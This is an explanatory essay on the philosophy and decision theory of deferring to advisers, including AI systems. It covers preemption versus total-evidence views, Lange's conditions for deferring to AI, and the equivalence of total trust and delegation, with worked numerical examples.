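# Epistemic and Practical Deference to AI Advisers in High-Stakes Decisions

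## What is the difference between believing an adviser and doing what it says?

Epistemic and practical deference are two ways of relying on an adviser, meaning any person or system that gives information or recommendations to someone making a decision. A person defers epistemically by letting an adviser's view settle, or largely settle, what they believe. They defer practically by doing what the adviser recommends because the adviser recommends it. A patient who accepts her surgeon's figures about an operation defers epistemically. If she then has the operation because the surgeon told her to, she also defers practically.

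Everyone relies heavily on others for what they believe. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) opens with C. S. Lewis's estimate that people hold ninety-nine per cent of their beliefs on someone's authority. But people can believe an adviser without doing what it says. Some patients who would never dispute a doctor's account of a disease still turn down the treatment, and their reasoning may be sound even if the refusal looks stubborn.

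*Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) gives an example of a patient who can believe all the facts her doctor tells her and still decline the doctor's recommendation. She is 43 and has a breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. Her doctor lays out the options, and she accepts the account without checking it elsewhere. The doctor then recommends surgery and radiation for the tumour, plus chemotherapy to stop the cancer spreading, and warns that the chemotherapy will mean months of great discomfort. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. She may decline because she thinks the doctor underrates how much the job matters to her, or because she thinks the doctor minimised the medical risk without considering her circumstances.

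Bennett says this patient has "epistemic trust" in her doctor but lacks "recommendation trust", which means believing one should do something because the trusted person said so. Recommendation trust does not amount to practical deference, since someone can accept that she ought to have chemotherapy and still not turn up for it.

### The parts of a recommendation

A recommendation is advice that names an action, unlike a report or a probability. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, helps to show what goes into one. Someone has to list the options and assign a probability to each outcome that each option might lead to. Each outcome also needs a utility, a number for how good the person deciding considers it. Limits such as a law, a promise or a budget may rule out some options. The standard rule is to choose the permitted option with the highest expected utility, which is the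 sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Imagine an operation with a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of damaging the patient's voice. A cure has a utility of 1, and waiting has a guaranteed utility of 0.7. Two patients hear these odds from the same surgeon and believe them. One assigns voice damage a utility of 0. The other sings for a living and assigns it -3.

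| Patient | Operate | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the damage at 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 | 0.70 | Operate |
| Singer, rates the damage at -3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-3) = 0.60 | 0.70 | Wait |

The two patients agree about every probability but should still make opposite choices. The better choice changes at -2, so anyone who rates the damage worse than that should wait.

A rating of -3 means that the singer would prefer the operation to waiting only if the chance of a cure were above 92.5% (0.925 × 1 + 0.075 × (-3) = 0.70). The other patient would accept any chance above 70%. Utilities therefore also determine how accurate the surgeon has to be. If the true chance of a cure is 93%, the surgeon's figure of 90% leads the singer to wait when she should have the operation, while the other patient should have it on either figure.

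The options and the limits can also change the answer. Suppose the surgeon never mentioned a drug treatment that is certain to be worth 0.8 to either patient. "Wait" was good advice for the singer when she had only two options, but this third option makes it bad advice. Or suppose the operation needs a blood transfusion and the patient's faith forbids one. Then the operation is ruled out, however high its expected utility. Expertise about probabilities covers only one of these four parts. A surgeon's training will probably help with the options as well, but not with judging how much a patient values her voice.

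People may believe what public health experts say about a virus and still question their advice. Bennett gives three hypothetical examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. Person A thinks the experts gave personal liberty too little weight, which is a disagreement about utilities. Person B shares the experts' goal of keeping the health service running, but thinks that protecting the economy, and so future health funding, would serve that goal better than minimising hospital admissions. Person C belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that the experts overlooked people like them, for example by relying on working from home, which suits office workers better than lower-paid service workers.

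Bennett treats person B as accepting the facts and rejecting only the advice, but this seems less clear than he suggests. Whether a recession would hurt the health service more than a wave of admissions is also a factual question, though epidemiology alone cannot answer it. The probabilities behind a recommendation can come from several fields, and an adviser may be an expert in only one of them.

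People can follow advisers who don't share their values. Bennett requires only that the person have good reason to think the adviser has good reason to believe the recommendation fits the person's values. A surgeon who cares nothing for music can still ask the singer about her career, arrive at a figure of about -3, and tell her to wait.

Evidence of this kind of understanding is harder to find than evidence of expertise. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed four things that lay people can check in a scientist: credentials, honesty, willingness to answer objections properly, and agreement with other experts. Bennett thinks honesty and answering objections remain useful checks when the expert gives a recommendation. But credentials don't show that an expert understands what a stranger cares about. Agreement among experts might even count against them, because it could reflect a social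 background that they share with each other but not with the public.

One could object that values affect factual advice too. Epidemiologists building a forecast have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate infections, and they may not be able to decide from the evidence alone. Bennett grants this, but replies that a person can approve of the caution in a forecast and still reject the policy that officials base on it. That reply is enough to distinguish the two kinds of deference, but asking an adviser for "just the facts" still won't always keep the adviser's values out of the answer.

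### Deferring about one's own good

Prudential deference is practical deference about what is good for the person deciding, rather than what is morally right. Moral deference has its own large literature. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* describes a debate between pessimists, who find something wrong with believing moral claims purely on someone's word, and optimists, who think doing so can improve moral decisions.

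Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that the oddness of relying on someone's word about moral questions extends to prudential ones. It is normal to take a friend's word for where the stadium is, but strange to conclude that watching boxing is wrong only because the friend said so. Fletcher thinks it is similarly strange to accept on someone's bare word that one life would be better for you than another. His claim is about forming that judgement, not acting on it.

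Fletcher argues that patients usually defer to doctors only about how to get healthy, because both already take it for granted that health is good. Ordinary medical advice is therefore not the counterexample it may appear to be. Deference seems odd again if the patient defers on whether she would be better off giving up athletic achievement for somewhat better health. In the operation example, the first kind of deference is asking the surgeon for the 90% probability, and the second is asking for the value of -3.

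This division may be a little too simple. A surgeon who has watched many patients live with a damaged voice may know better than the singer how bad it is, and the singer would be foolish to ignore that. But most of this knowledge is about what the singer's life would be like, and she still has to work out how much that matters to her.

### Advice, orders and delegation

People also do as they are told for reasons unrelated to expertise. Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring*, an essay for the effective altruism community, distinguishes two grounds for deferring. In "epistemic deferring", a person gives someone else's view more weight than their own because they think that person is better placed to know. In "deferring to authority", they go along with a view because of a social contract, as when someone puts up a fire alarm because a boss, a client or the law requires it.

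This distinction concerns why a person defers, not what they defer about. On Cotton-Barratt's account, someone can defer epistemically about what to do, as when they take a lawyer's word for the right way to handle a common situation. Someone can also defer to authority about a fact. His example, which he treats as less central, is a person who joins a startup and adopts the belief that it will succeed as part of the implicit deal. A patient who has an operation because her surgeon knows best is therefore deferring practically on epistemic grounds. This doesn't mean she owes the surgeon obedience. That would require the surgeon to have practical authority, the standing to give directives that others have a duty, or a special kind of reason, to follow.

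Cotton-Barratt also points out that Sarah can end up worse off by deferring to Aditi, even if Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah. There may be too much context for Sarah to explain, or too much detail in the right decision for Aditi to explain back. This problem comes up more often with decisions than with facts, because a good decision about someone's career may not fit in a short message the way a date or a dosage does.

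Advice differs from an order in how a person can challenge it. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, imagines a parent sending a teenager off to a party. "Be home by 10:30" is an order and "Don't drink more than two beers" is advice, because the household has rules about curfew but none about drinking. The teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third beer, and if he wins the argument, the parent has to take the advice back. But even if he shows that 11:30 would be just as safe, the curfew stands until the parent changes her mind. Habgood-Coote traces the point to Hobbes, who held that the reason to follow counsel comes from what is advised, while the reason to obey a command comes from the commander's will.

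Delegation means letting the adviser's choice take effect without a fresh decision by the person advised. An investor who reads a suggestion to sell and then sells has deferred, while one who lets the software trade on the account has delegated. The line is easy to cross by accident, as another of Habgood-Coote's examples shows. Tariq asks Hannah for a marathon training plan and decides to follow the one she draws up. She then starts phoning early in the morning to wake him, dropping off meals and booking his physio sessions. This might help him, but she is now treating his marathon as a joint project, and he is entitled to tell her to stop.

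### What kind of act is advising?

Theorists disagree about what people do when they advise. On the assertive account, advising is telling someone something relevant to their decision ("watering your seedlings helps them to root"). On the directive account, advising is closer to commanding, but its force comes from the adviser's knowledge of what is good for the hearer ("water your seedlings!"). John Searle, one of the main theorists of speech acts (the things people do by speaking), took the assertive view in 1969. He distinguished "advising that" from "advising to" in 1979, and by 1985 he had classified advising as a directive.

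The accounts also differ on whether advice can create a reason. In *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Hinchman accepts that an adviser sometimes just helps someone act on a reason he already has, for instance by giving him useful information. When the person has no such reason, Hinchman thinks the adviser can give him one by inviting his trust.

Habgood-Coote thinks the assertive and directive accounts of advice are both too narrow. A financial adviser can set out facts about the market without hinting at where to invest, and "Take up running!" recommends something without stating any fact. Someone can even advise purely by asking questions. In his example, Fred is thinking of leaving his hometown without his partner and wonders whether they should stay together. His friend Alex asks how the relationship is going, whether he has considered ways of handling the distance, and what his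 partner thinks. She seems to have advised him without recommending anything.

A defender of either account could say that all of these cases contain a hidden assertion, or a hidden directive. Habgood-Coote replies that the evidence for hidden assertions is about as good as that for hidden directives, so this move can't tell us which account is right. He proposes instead that advising is a way of thinking a problem through together. The adviser treats the problem as shared, but this is a kind of pretence, because the problem, the reasons that bear on it and the responsibility for solving it all stay with the person advised. In *Recognise the point of giving advice and you can do it better*, a popular version of the argument in the magazine Psyche, he adds that this person takes back control when it is time to decide.

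This account fits advice between equals, where neither person needs to know more than the other. It also explains why a surgeon who says "operate" only because the hospital needs the income isn't really advising, even if every probability the surgeon gives is correct. It gives less help to the people who most need to defer. Habgood-Coote recognises that some people are out of their depth and need a bare recommendation, and that they must then make sure the adviser is trustworthy and has their interests at heart, but describing the exchange as thinking together doesn't tell them how.

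### Why AI advisers raise the question again

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), many people now grant AI systems epistemic authority for tasks from rewording emails to summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes user attitudes that range from treating AI as a tool to deferring to it almost totally.

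*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes AI designed for practical problem-solving from "epistemic" AI systems, which mainly provide information. A general-purpose chatbot can act as both in one answer. If the singer asks about her operation, it can give her the 90% figure and advise her to go ahead without mentioning how bad a damaged voice would be. She can check the figure against published results, but she may not notice that the advice also depends on a utility, which she can't check because nobody wrote it down.

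She also has two separate things to be unsure about. Philosophers often analyse trustworthiness as reliability plus something else, usually goodwill, and the lecture slides *Credible LLMs* (2025) apply this analysis to AI advice. With a surgeon, the singer has some evidence of both from the surgeon's professional training and from their conversations. With an AI system, she may not know how often it is right about cases like hers, or whether it favours the outcomes she would favour.

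It is also unclear who is responsible for the advice. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that statements, promises and orders always create commitments to particular people, so a surgeon who tells the singer that the operation is safe owes her an explanation if it isn't. A chatbot can produce the same sentence without anyone having made that commitment, and Löhr doubts that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy can close this gap.

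## When should an adviser's view of the facts replace your own?

A patient who asks a surgeon about an operation often already has an opinion, based on her symptoms, her reading or a friend who had the same operation. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with that opinion after hearing the surgeon's. On the preemption view, the surgeon's opinion replaces her own reasons, while on the total evidence view it is strong evidence that she should combine with everything else she knows.

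### The case for preemption

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski did most to popularise preemption, an idea she adapts from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question "and is not simply added to them". Someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Her second test is whether believing them is more likely to leave you with a belief that survives your own reflection.

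You can still be aware of your own reasons after an adviser's view replaces them. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these things when deciding to stop.

The main argument for preemption also comes from Raz and is based on track records. Suppose you and an adviser answer a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer is equally likely at the start. The adviser gets 90% right and you get 70% right. Your errors are independent of the adviser's, so you are no more likely to be wrong when the adviser is wrong. Over 1,000 questions, you can expect to disagree 340 times, with the adviser right in 270 of those cases (0.9 × 0.3) and you right in 70 (0.7 × 0.1).

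If you always side with the adviser, you get 900 answers right. If you instead overrule the adviser in a random tenth of your disagreements, you gain 7 right answers and lose 27, which leaves you with 880. Raz argues that whenever you follow your own judgment over the adviser's, you reintroduce your own higher rate of error.

Zagzebski supports the argument with guessing experiments, which Lackey retells. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always pick green, so they are right 75% of the time. People pick green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

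Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* defends preemption by appealing to how people criticise each other. If you tell a friend to take the doctor's word for something, you can't complain that she failed to weigh all the evidence. Parents who install cameras all over the house don't really trust the babysitter. Keren thinks that with a true authority, weighing the evidence yourself is irresponsible. The argument seems to give a fair account of what people mean by believing someone on authority, but it leaves open whether they should do it.

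### The case for weighing everything

Lackey thinks that people should treat experts as advisers, never as authorities. Expert witnesses at a trial give evidence, often on opposing sides, and the jurors have to assess all of it. If jurors treated the experts as authorities, the jury would have little to do.

One difficulty is that many people have nothing to weigh. Someone who hears a forensic scientist talk about gunshot residue may have no idea how to evaluate the claims. Lackey replies that this person can still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, and that the scientist's word may then outweigh everything else. The listener believes the expert, as she would on preemption, but she hasn't excluded any evidence.

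This also gives Lackey an answer to the track-record argument. You could weigh the adviser's word against your own, give the adviser's more weight in all 340 disagreements, and still get 900 answers right. The argument therefore supports following the adviser, but not replacing your reasons with the adviser's view.

Lackey adds that you could do better than 900 by following the adviser except when you are certain that the adviser is wrong. This works only if you are right in more than half of the disagreements where you are certain, and in the example you are right in just 21% of disagreements overall. A defender of preemption can say that if you can identify a group of cases where you are usually right, the adviser was never your superior on those questions. That seems correct, but it makes preemption hard to apply to a whole subject, because even a very good adviser may have weaknesses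 that an outsider can see.

The two views come apart more clearly over how confident you should be.

| | Share of questions | Chance that the adviser is right | Confidence on preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| You agree | 66% | 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = about 95% | 90% |
| You disagree | 34% | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = about 79% | 90% |

On both views, you should believe the adviser when you disagree. But if you are considering an action that makes sense only when you are at least 85% confident, preemption implies that you should go ahead, while the total evidence view implies that you shouldn't.

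Preemption can lead people to act when they shouldn't. Suppose an action gains 3 if the adviser is right and loses 17 if the adviser is wrong, which makes 85% the break-even point. Over the 1,000 questions, acting on every answer yields 1,000 (900 × 3 − 100 × 17). Acting only when you and the adviser agree yields 1,380 (630 × 3 − 30 × 17), so acting despite your own disagreement loses you 380. Preemption can also make people too cautious. The singer in the earlier example needed a 92.5% chance of a cure before she would choose the operation. Under preemption, an adviser with a 90% record could never make her that confident, but the adviser's answer combined with her own independent judgement could.

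Zagzebski writes about belief, not percentages, so the 90% is an interpretation of her view. She could say that your confidence should come from the adviser's record in cases where the two of you disagree, which would give 79%. But sorting the record that way uses your own opinion as evidence, which preemption forbids.

### When your own opinion adds nothing

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose you still get 70% right, but only because you give the adviser's answer three times in four, whether or not the adviser is right (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70). Whether you agree with the adviser is then no evidence of whether the adviser is right, so you should be 90% confident in the adviser's answer either way, and the total evidence view and preemption give the same result. This could happen if your opinion rests entirely on evidence that the adviser has already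 taken into account. Adding your opinion to the adviser's would then count that evidence twice.

We can also compare the views by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs alone. A common measure is the squared gap between your confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. In the independent case, preemption averages 0.090 and the total evidence view averages 0.084. Both views lead to the same answers, so the total evidence view scores better only because it gives the right level of confidence in each.

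So far you have known that the adviser is better than you. In real life you would have to estimate this too. A simple accuracy-based model uses a weighted average, where q is your confidence that the adviser is in a better position than you to judge:

new confidence = q × adviser's confidence + (1 − q) × your own confidence

Suppose the adviser is 90% confident that a claim is true and you are 30% confident. If you are 95% sure that the adviser knows better, you should move to 87%. If you are 80% sure, you should move only to 78%. An action that requires 85% confidence in the claim therefore requires you to be about 92% sure that the adviser knows better. You should adopt the adviser's exact figure only if you are certain that the adviser knows better, so preemption, in which the adviser's view replaces your own, is a limiting case that people may never quite reach. With a well-established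 expert, the difference between your revised figure and the expert's may be too small to matter.

The weighted average always falls between the two starting figures, so it can't produce the 95% that you should reach when two independent judges agree. It works when the adviser already has all your evidence. If you know something relevant that the adviser doesn't, you should tell them and ask again, or at least try to work out what they would believe after hearing it.

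### What can go wrong with preemption

People who replace their own reasons with an adviser's, as preemption requires, may accept anything the adviser says. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski thinks the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient trusts her own belief that this is too many pills more than her judgement of the doctor. Lackey objects that the advice sounds crazy only because of everything else the patient knows about pills, and preemption was supposed to set that knowledge aside.

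A reasonable reply is that the patient's knowledge about pills can be excluded when she asks how many to take, but still count when she asks whether this doctor is competent. If she is 99% sure of the doctor and 99.9999% sure about the pills, she should stop trusting the doctor. But Lackey is right that this is still weighing, even if it happens one step earlier. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) treats the same tension, between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority, as one of the main challenges for laypeople who rely on experts.

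A second worry is that preemption can make bad communities look rational. Lackey's example is a woman raised among white supremacists. She may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she could work out alone, since the group taught her most of what she reflects with. Zagzebski accepts a version of this danger in her reply to another critic, but answers that people can still recognise wisdom across different periods of history and have no better alternative than trusting the wisest people they can find. This won't help someone whose group chose her examples of wisdom. The total evidence view doesn't fully solve her problem either, because the group has also controlled most of her evidence, so weighing it helps her mainly when she gets some from outside the group.

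The third objection is that preemption can leave you without your own grounds for a belief. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), criticises preemption as a "Hobbesian approach" and prefers to give a person's own considerations "their proper place in the web of reasons". Dormandy, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?* (2017), argues that people who have good reasons for a belief but don't use them are no longer justified in the way they hold it. For example, a patient's swollen ankles might support her doctor's diagnosis, but under preemption her belief rests only on the doctor's word. If she later finds out that the doctor is a fraud, she may have stopped noticing her ankles months ago and have no evidence of her own to fall back on. Lackey thinks this could be catastrophic for someone who has relied on one authority for years.

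According to Popowicz in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Zagzebski thinks that people who have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their reasons should choose more true beliefs. But in the 90/70 example they don't have to choose, because someone who weighs everything correctly gets the same 900 right answers and also has a better idea of which ones to doubt.

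People may not correctly weigh an adviser's view against their own. Suppose you are right 70% of the time but think you are right 95% of the time. You would then side with yourself in all 340 disagreements and get only 700 answers right. Lackey herself describes someone who is bad at spotting sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If this person weighs the colleague's word against his own impressions, sexism may affect the weighing too. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* links the widespread distrust of experts to the ideal of unrestricted use of one's own critical thinking. Preemption may therefore be a sensible rule for people who overrate themselves, even though the total evidence view describes the ideal better.

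### Can an AI system be an authority?

Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to a review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange argues more fully that some AI systems are authorities, which he calls "artificial epistemic authorities". He points out that AI systems already give information and advice that people used to get from human experts, and that some outperform experts in narrow areas. AI systems can also detect patterns that no human would find, which leaves users in the position of laypeople. Human experts can be hard to follow too, so the opacity of AI doesn't stop it from being an authority.

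When an adviser's view should replace your own depends on what counts as an authority. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange contrasts these with the philosopher Rico Hauswald's functionalist view, which requires only that an authority be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange thinks the belief-based accounts must be wrong because it is so natural to see AI systems as authorities. This argument needs more support, since a critic could reply that people who see AI systems this way are mistaken.

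Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so accurate predictions aren't enough. They think a person who makes good use of an AI system can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, they allow AI on its own only weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to another critic, Boisseau, that the comparison of AI with experts was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable.

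For Popowicz, a doctor has authority because she can take part in the practice of medicine, with its methods, standards of evidence and rules of conduct, and can give patients access to what that practice produces. This suggests an argument against treating medical AI as an authority. Medical researchers and doctors look for causes they can test, while a machine-learning system finds statistical correlations. If medicine needs causes, then AI is a useful tool for doctors and should be subject to the standards of medical practice.

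How important it is to understand why an answer is correct depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a scan shows a tumour may need only an accurate correlation. If she wants to know what effect removing it would have, a correlation among past patients could mislead her, because the patients who had surgery may already have been healthier. Understanding also matters when somebody challenges the answer. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda may know that it's true, but she can't answer his questions. A doctor who passes on the output of an opaque AI system is in much the same position.

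Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can look for one who explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. This advice may not apply to chatbots, which can explain an answer clearly and patiently whether or not it is correct.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks the standard objections to it are stronger for AI than for human experts. An AI system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume it has already considered any point they might raise. It can also entrench people in a bad community without their noticing, by shaping what they see. Lange thinks AI lacks the warning signs that human experts sometimes give, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output gets no reasons in return. These last two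 points fit an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and offer reasons. But a chatbot's doubts and reasons are of little use unless they track how likely its answer is to be wrong.

Lange calls his alternative a total evidence view. It has four conditions, and a user should withhold or revisit deference if any of them holds:

- The question falls outside the area in which the AI has been validated.
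- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise the user defers. Lange thinks few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, though some medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close.

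It is unclear how much this differs from preemption in practice. A user who accepts preemption would also stop deferring to an AI that was biased or outside its area of expertise, because she would no longer have grounds to think it more reliable than she is. Lackey points out that disagreement between authorities is a harder problem for preemption, because a person can't adopt two opposite views and isn't supposed to weigh them.

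Preemption and Lange's view differ most clearly when a person has evidence that the AI lacks. Suppose a patient takes a drug that doesn't appear in her records. The AI may still be more reliable than she is, so under preemption she should accept its answer. On Lange's view, she should tell the AI about the drug or weigh the information herself. Lange's advice is better, provided the AI changes its answer because of the drug and not just because she pushed back.

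Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree about a diagnosis only because they read the same scan differently. The case is within the AI's area, there is no sign of bias, and no other authority has objected. If the doctor's reading doesn't count as an independent reason, Lange's default is to defer, and if deferring means adopting the AI's 90% confidence, she is as overconfident as she would be under preemption. If her reading does count, she has to withhold deference every time they disagree, which is in 34% of cases, even though the AI is right in most of them.

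Lange could avoid this by still deferring when she disagrees with the AI, but with less confidence. This would fit his own definition of an AI's output as one reason among others, but not a rule that only lets her defer or withhold. She would also have to read the scan before seeing the AI's answer, since otherwise her opinion may just echo it. She could then accept the AI's diagnosis as more likely, at 79%, and still order another test before operating.

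## If you trust an adviser's beliefs, should you let it decide for you?

A doctor who trusts an AI's diagnosis more than her own still has to choose a treatment. Letting the AI choose that too may seem natural, since better beliefs usually lead to better decisions. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". On their account, you defer to someone's opinions if you would rather give them power of attorney over any decision than make it using your own probabilities.

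There is a proof of a precise version of the claim that, if you trust an adviser's beliefs, you should let it decide for you. The proof covers only decisions that combine the adviser's probabilities with your own utilities.

### Reflection, Value and Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues write π for your probabilities and P for the adviser's, whatever they turn out to be. The best-known rule for deferring is Reflection, which tells you to adopt the adviser's probabilities when you learn them. If ρ is a particular set of probabilities and q is any claim, then:

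π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

The left side is your probability for q on the supposition that the adviser's probabilities are ρ.

Reflection is too strict. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, A and B, and you are 50-50 between them. You know that the adviser gives A a probability of 0.9 if A is the real world, and gives B a probability of 0.8 if B is. If you learn that the adviser gives A 0.9, you should be certain of A, because the adviser has that opinion only in A. Reflection would require you to give A a probability of 0.9 instead.

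The adviser can't reason in the same way because it isn't sure what its own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues call such an adviser "modest", meaning it is not certain that its opinions are the ones worth deferring to. You can't satisfy Reflection if you think the adviser might be modest. But this adviser is clearly worth listening to, because in both worlds it is closer to the truth than you are.

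A popular repair, New Reflection, tells you to adopt the opinions the adviser would have after learning what its own opinions were. This is too lenient a test for letting the adviser decide for you. Suppose that whichever world is true, the adviser gives it a probability of only 0.2. If the adviser learned its own opinions, it would become certain of the true world, just as you would, so you satisfy New Reflection. But if you let it bet for you, it would bet on the wrong world every time.

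Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff to you in every possible world. Let S be the strategy of taking whichever option has the highest expected payoff according to the adviser's probabilities. Value is the principle that, for every decision problem and every option O in it:

Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O)

Eπ is the average you expect, given your own probabilities. Value holds if you always expect to do at least as well by following the adviser as by picking an option yourself.

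Total Trust is about estimates instead of decisions. Let X be any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit on a bet, and let E(X) be the adviser's estimate of it. Then for every X and every threshold t:

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Under Total Trust, if you learn only that the adviser's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. Likewise, if you learn only that it is at most t, yours should be at most t. You don't have to match the adviser's number. In the two-world example, learning that the adviser gives A a probability of at least 0.9 raises your own to 1.

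### Why trust and delegation coincide

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite. So in that case, you should be willing to let an adviser's probabilities settle any decision if and only if you totally trust its estimates.

To see why Value requires Total Trust, imagine an adviser who is equally likely to estimate an investment's payoff at 10 or 5. If you heard 10, you would expect only 8, so you don't totally trust the adviser. Now suppose you must choose between the investment and a guaranteed 9. The adviser would choose the investment if its estimate was 10, giving you 8 on average, and the 9 otherwise. Following the adviser is therefore worth 8.5 on average, so you should take the guaranteed 9 instead. Any other failure of Total Trust leads to the same problem if the guaranteed amount is slightly below the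 threshold at which trust fails.

The other direction is easiest to show with two options. Let X be the payoff of the first option minus the payoff of the second. Leaving ties aside, the adviser picks the first option when its estimate of X is above zero. By Total Trust, your estimate of X in those cases is at least zero too. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the adviser picks the second option, so either way you expect its choice to be at least as good as the alternative.

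Longer lists of options need another step. Suppose you expected some fixed option to do better than whatever the adviser picks. Total Trust implies that the adviser would expect this too in at least one possible world, which is possible because a modest adviser is unsure what it will pick. Now consider the option and world for which this expected advantage is greatest. The adviser must pick that option in that world, since any option it expected to do better would have an even greater advantage. The option's real advantage over the adviser's pick is therefore zero. So if you learned that the adviser's estimate of the advantage was this high, your own estimate would be zero, which contradicts Total Trust because the adviser's estimate is positive.

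It matters that Total Trust covers every quantity. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was enough to trust the adviser about the probabilities of claims, including probabilities conditional on other claims. Two of his co-authors, Husic and Fitelson, used a computer to find a counterexample, in which you trust the adviser about every claim but still shouldn't let it decide whether to take a bet. The bet wins 29 in one world, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. You give these worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so you expect to lose 0.26. Whatever the adviser's probabilities are, it expects to gain at least 0.3 and takes the bet.

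### The link to accuracy

Value is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if you would always expect your own estimate to score better than any other particular number, so that you have no incentive to misreport it.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a simpler proof that also makes the link more intuitive. It scores a set of probabilities by the gambles that someone relying on them would accept, adding up the losses from gambles they wrongly accept and the missed winnings from gambles they wrongly refuse. Accuracy, on this score, is the quality of the decisions that the probabilities lead to. Your score can differ from the adviser's only because of gambles that one of you would accept and the other would refuse. If you totally trust the adviser, you expect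 its choice to be at least as good as yours on each of these gambles.

An adviser's better score on one measure of accuracy isn't enough reason to let it decide for you. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you think a claim is 40% likely, and the adviser will say either 90% or 40%, with equal chances. You think the claim is true in 80% of the cases where the adviser says 90%, and in none of the cases where it says 40%. Measured by the squared gap between probability and truth, where lower is better, the adviser's expected score is 0.165 and yours is 0.240. But a bet that gains 3 if the claim is true and loses 17 if it is false is worth taking only when the claim is more than 85% likely. The adviser would take this bet for you whenever it says 90%, and you would lose 1 each time on average (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17). On your own, you would turn the bet down.

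People often judge forecasters and AI systems by an average score of this kind. A good score may show that the adviser knows more than they do, but it doesn't show that they should let it make every decision.

### An adviser with a commission

The strategy in the theorem uses the adviser's probabilities and your utilities to choose from a fixed set of options. A real adviser that chooses for you may use its own utilities instead.

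In the first two-world example, the adviser gives the true world a probability of 0.9 or 0.8. Suppose you have to choose between two bets. The first pays +1 in A and −1 in B, and the second pays −1 in A and +1 in B. Without the adviser, your expected payoff from either bet is 0. Suppose also that the adviser cares about your payoff exactly as you do, but gets a private commission for recommending the first bet.

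| | World A | World B | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's estimate of the first bet | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | |
| Adviser's estimate of the second bet | −0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Your payoff with no commission | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Your payoff with a commission above 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In world B, the adviser thinks the second bet is better by 1.2, so a commission above 1.2 makes it recommend the first bet in both worlds. Its beliefs are as accurate as before and you still totally trust them, but its advice is now worthless.

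If the adviser is less confident, a much smaller commission can make its advice worthless. Suppose it assigns the true world a probability of only 0.55. Without a commission, it would still pick the right bet every time. But it thinks the right bet is better by only 0.2, so any commission above 0.2 makes its advice worthless.

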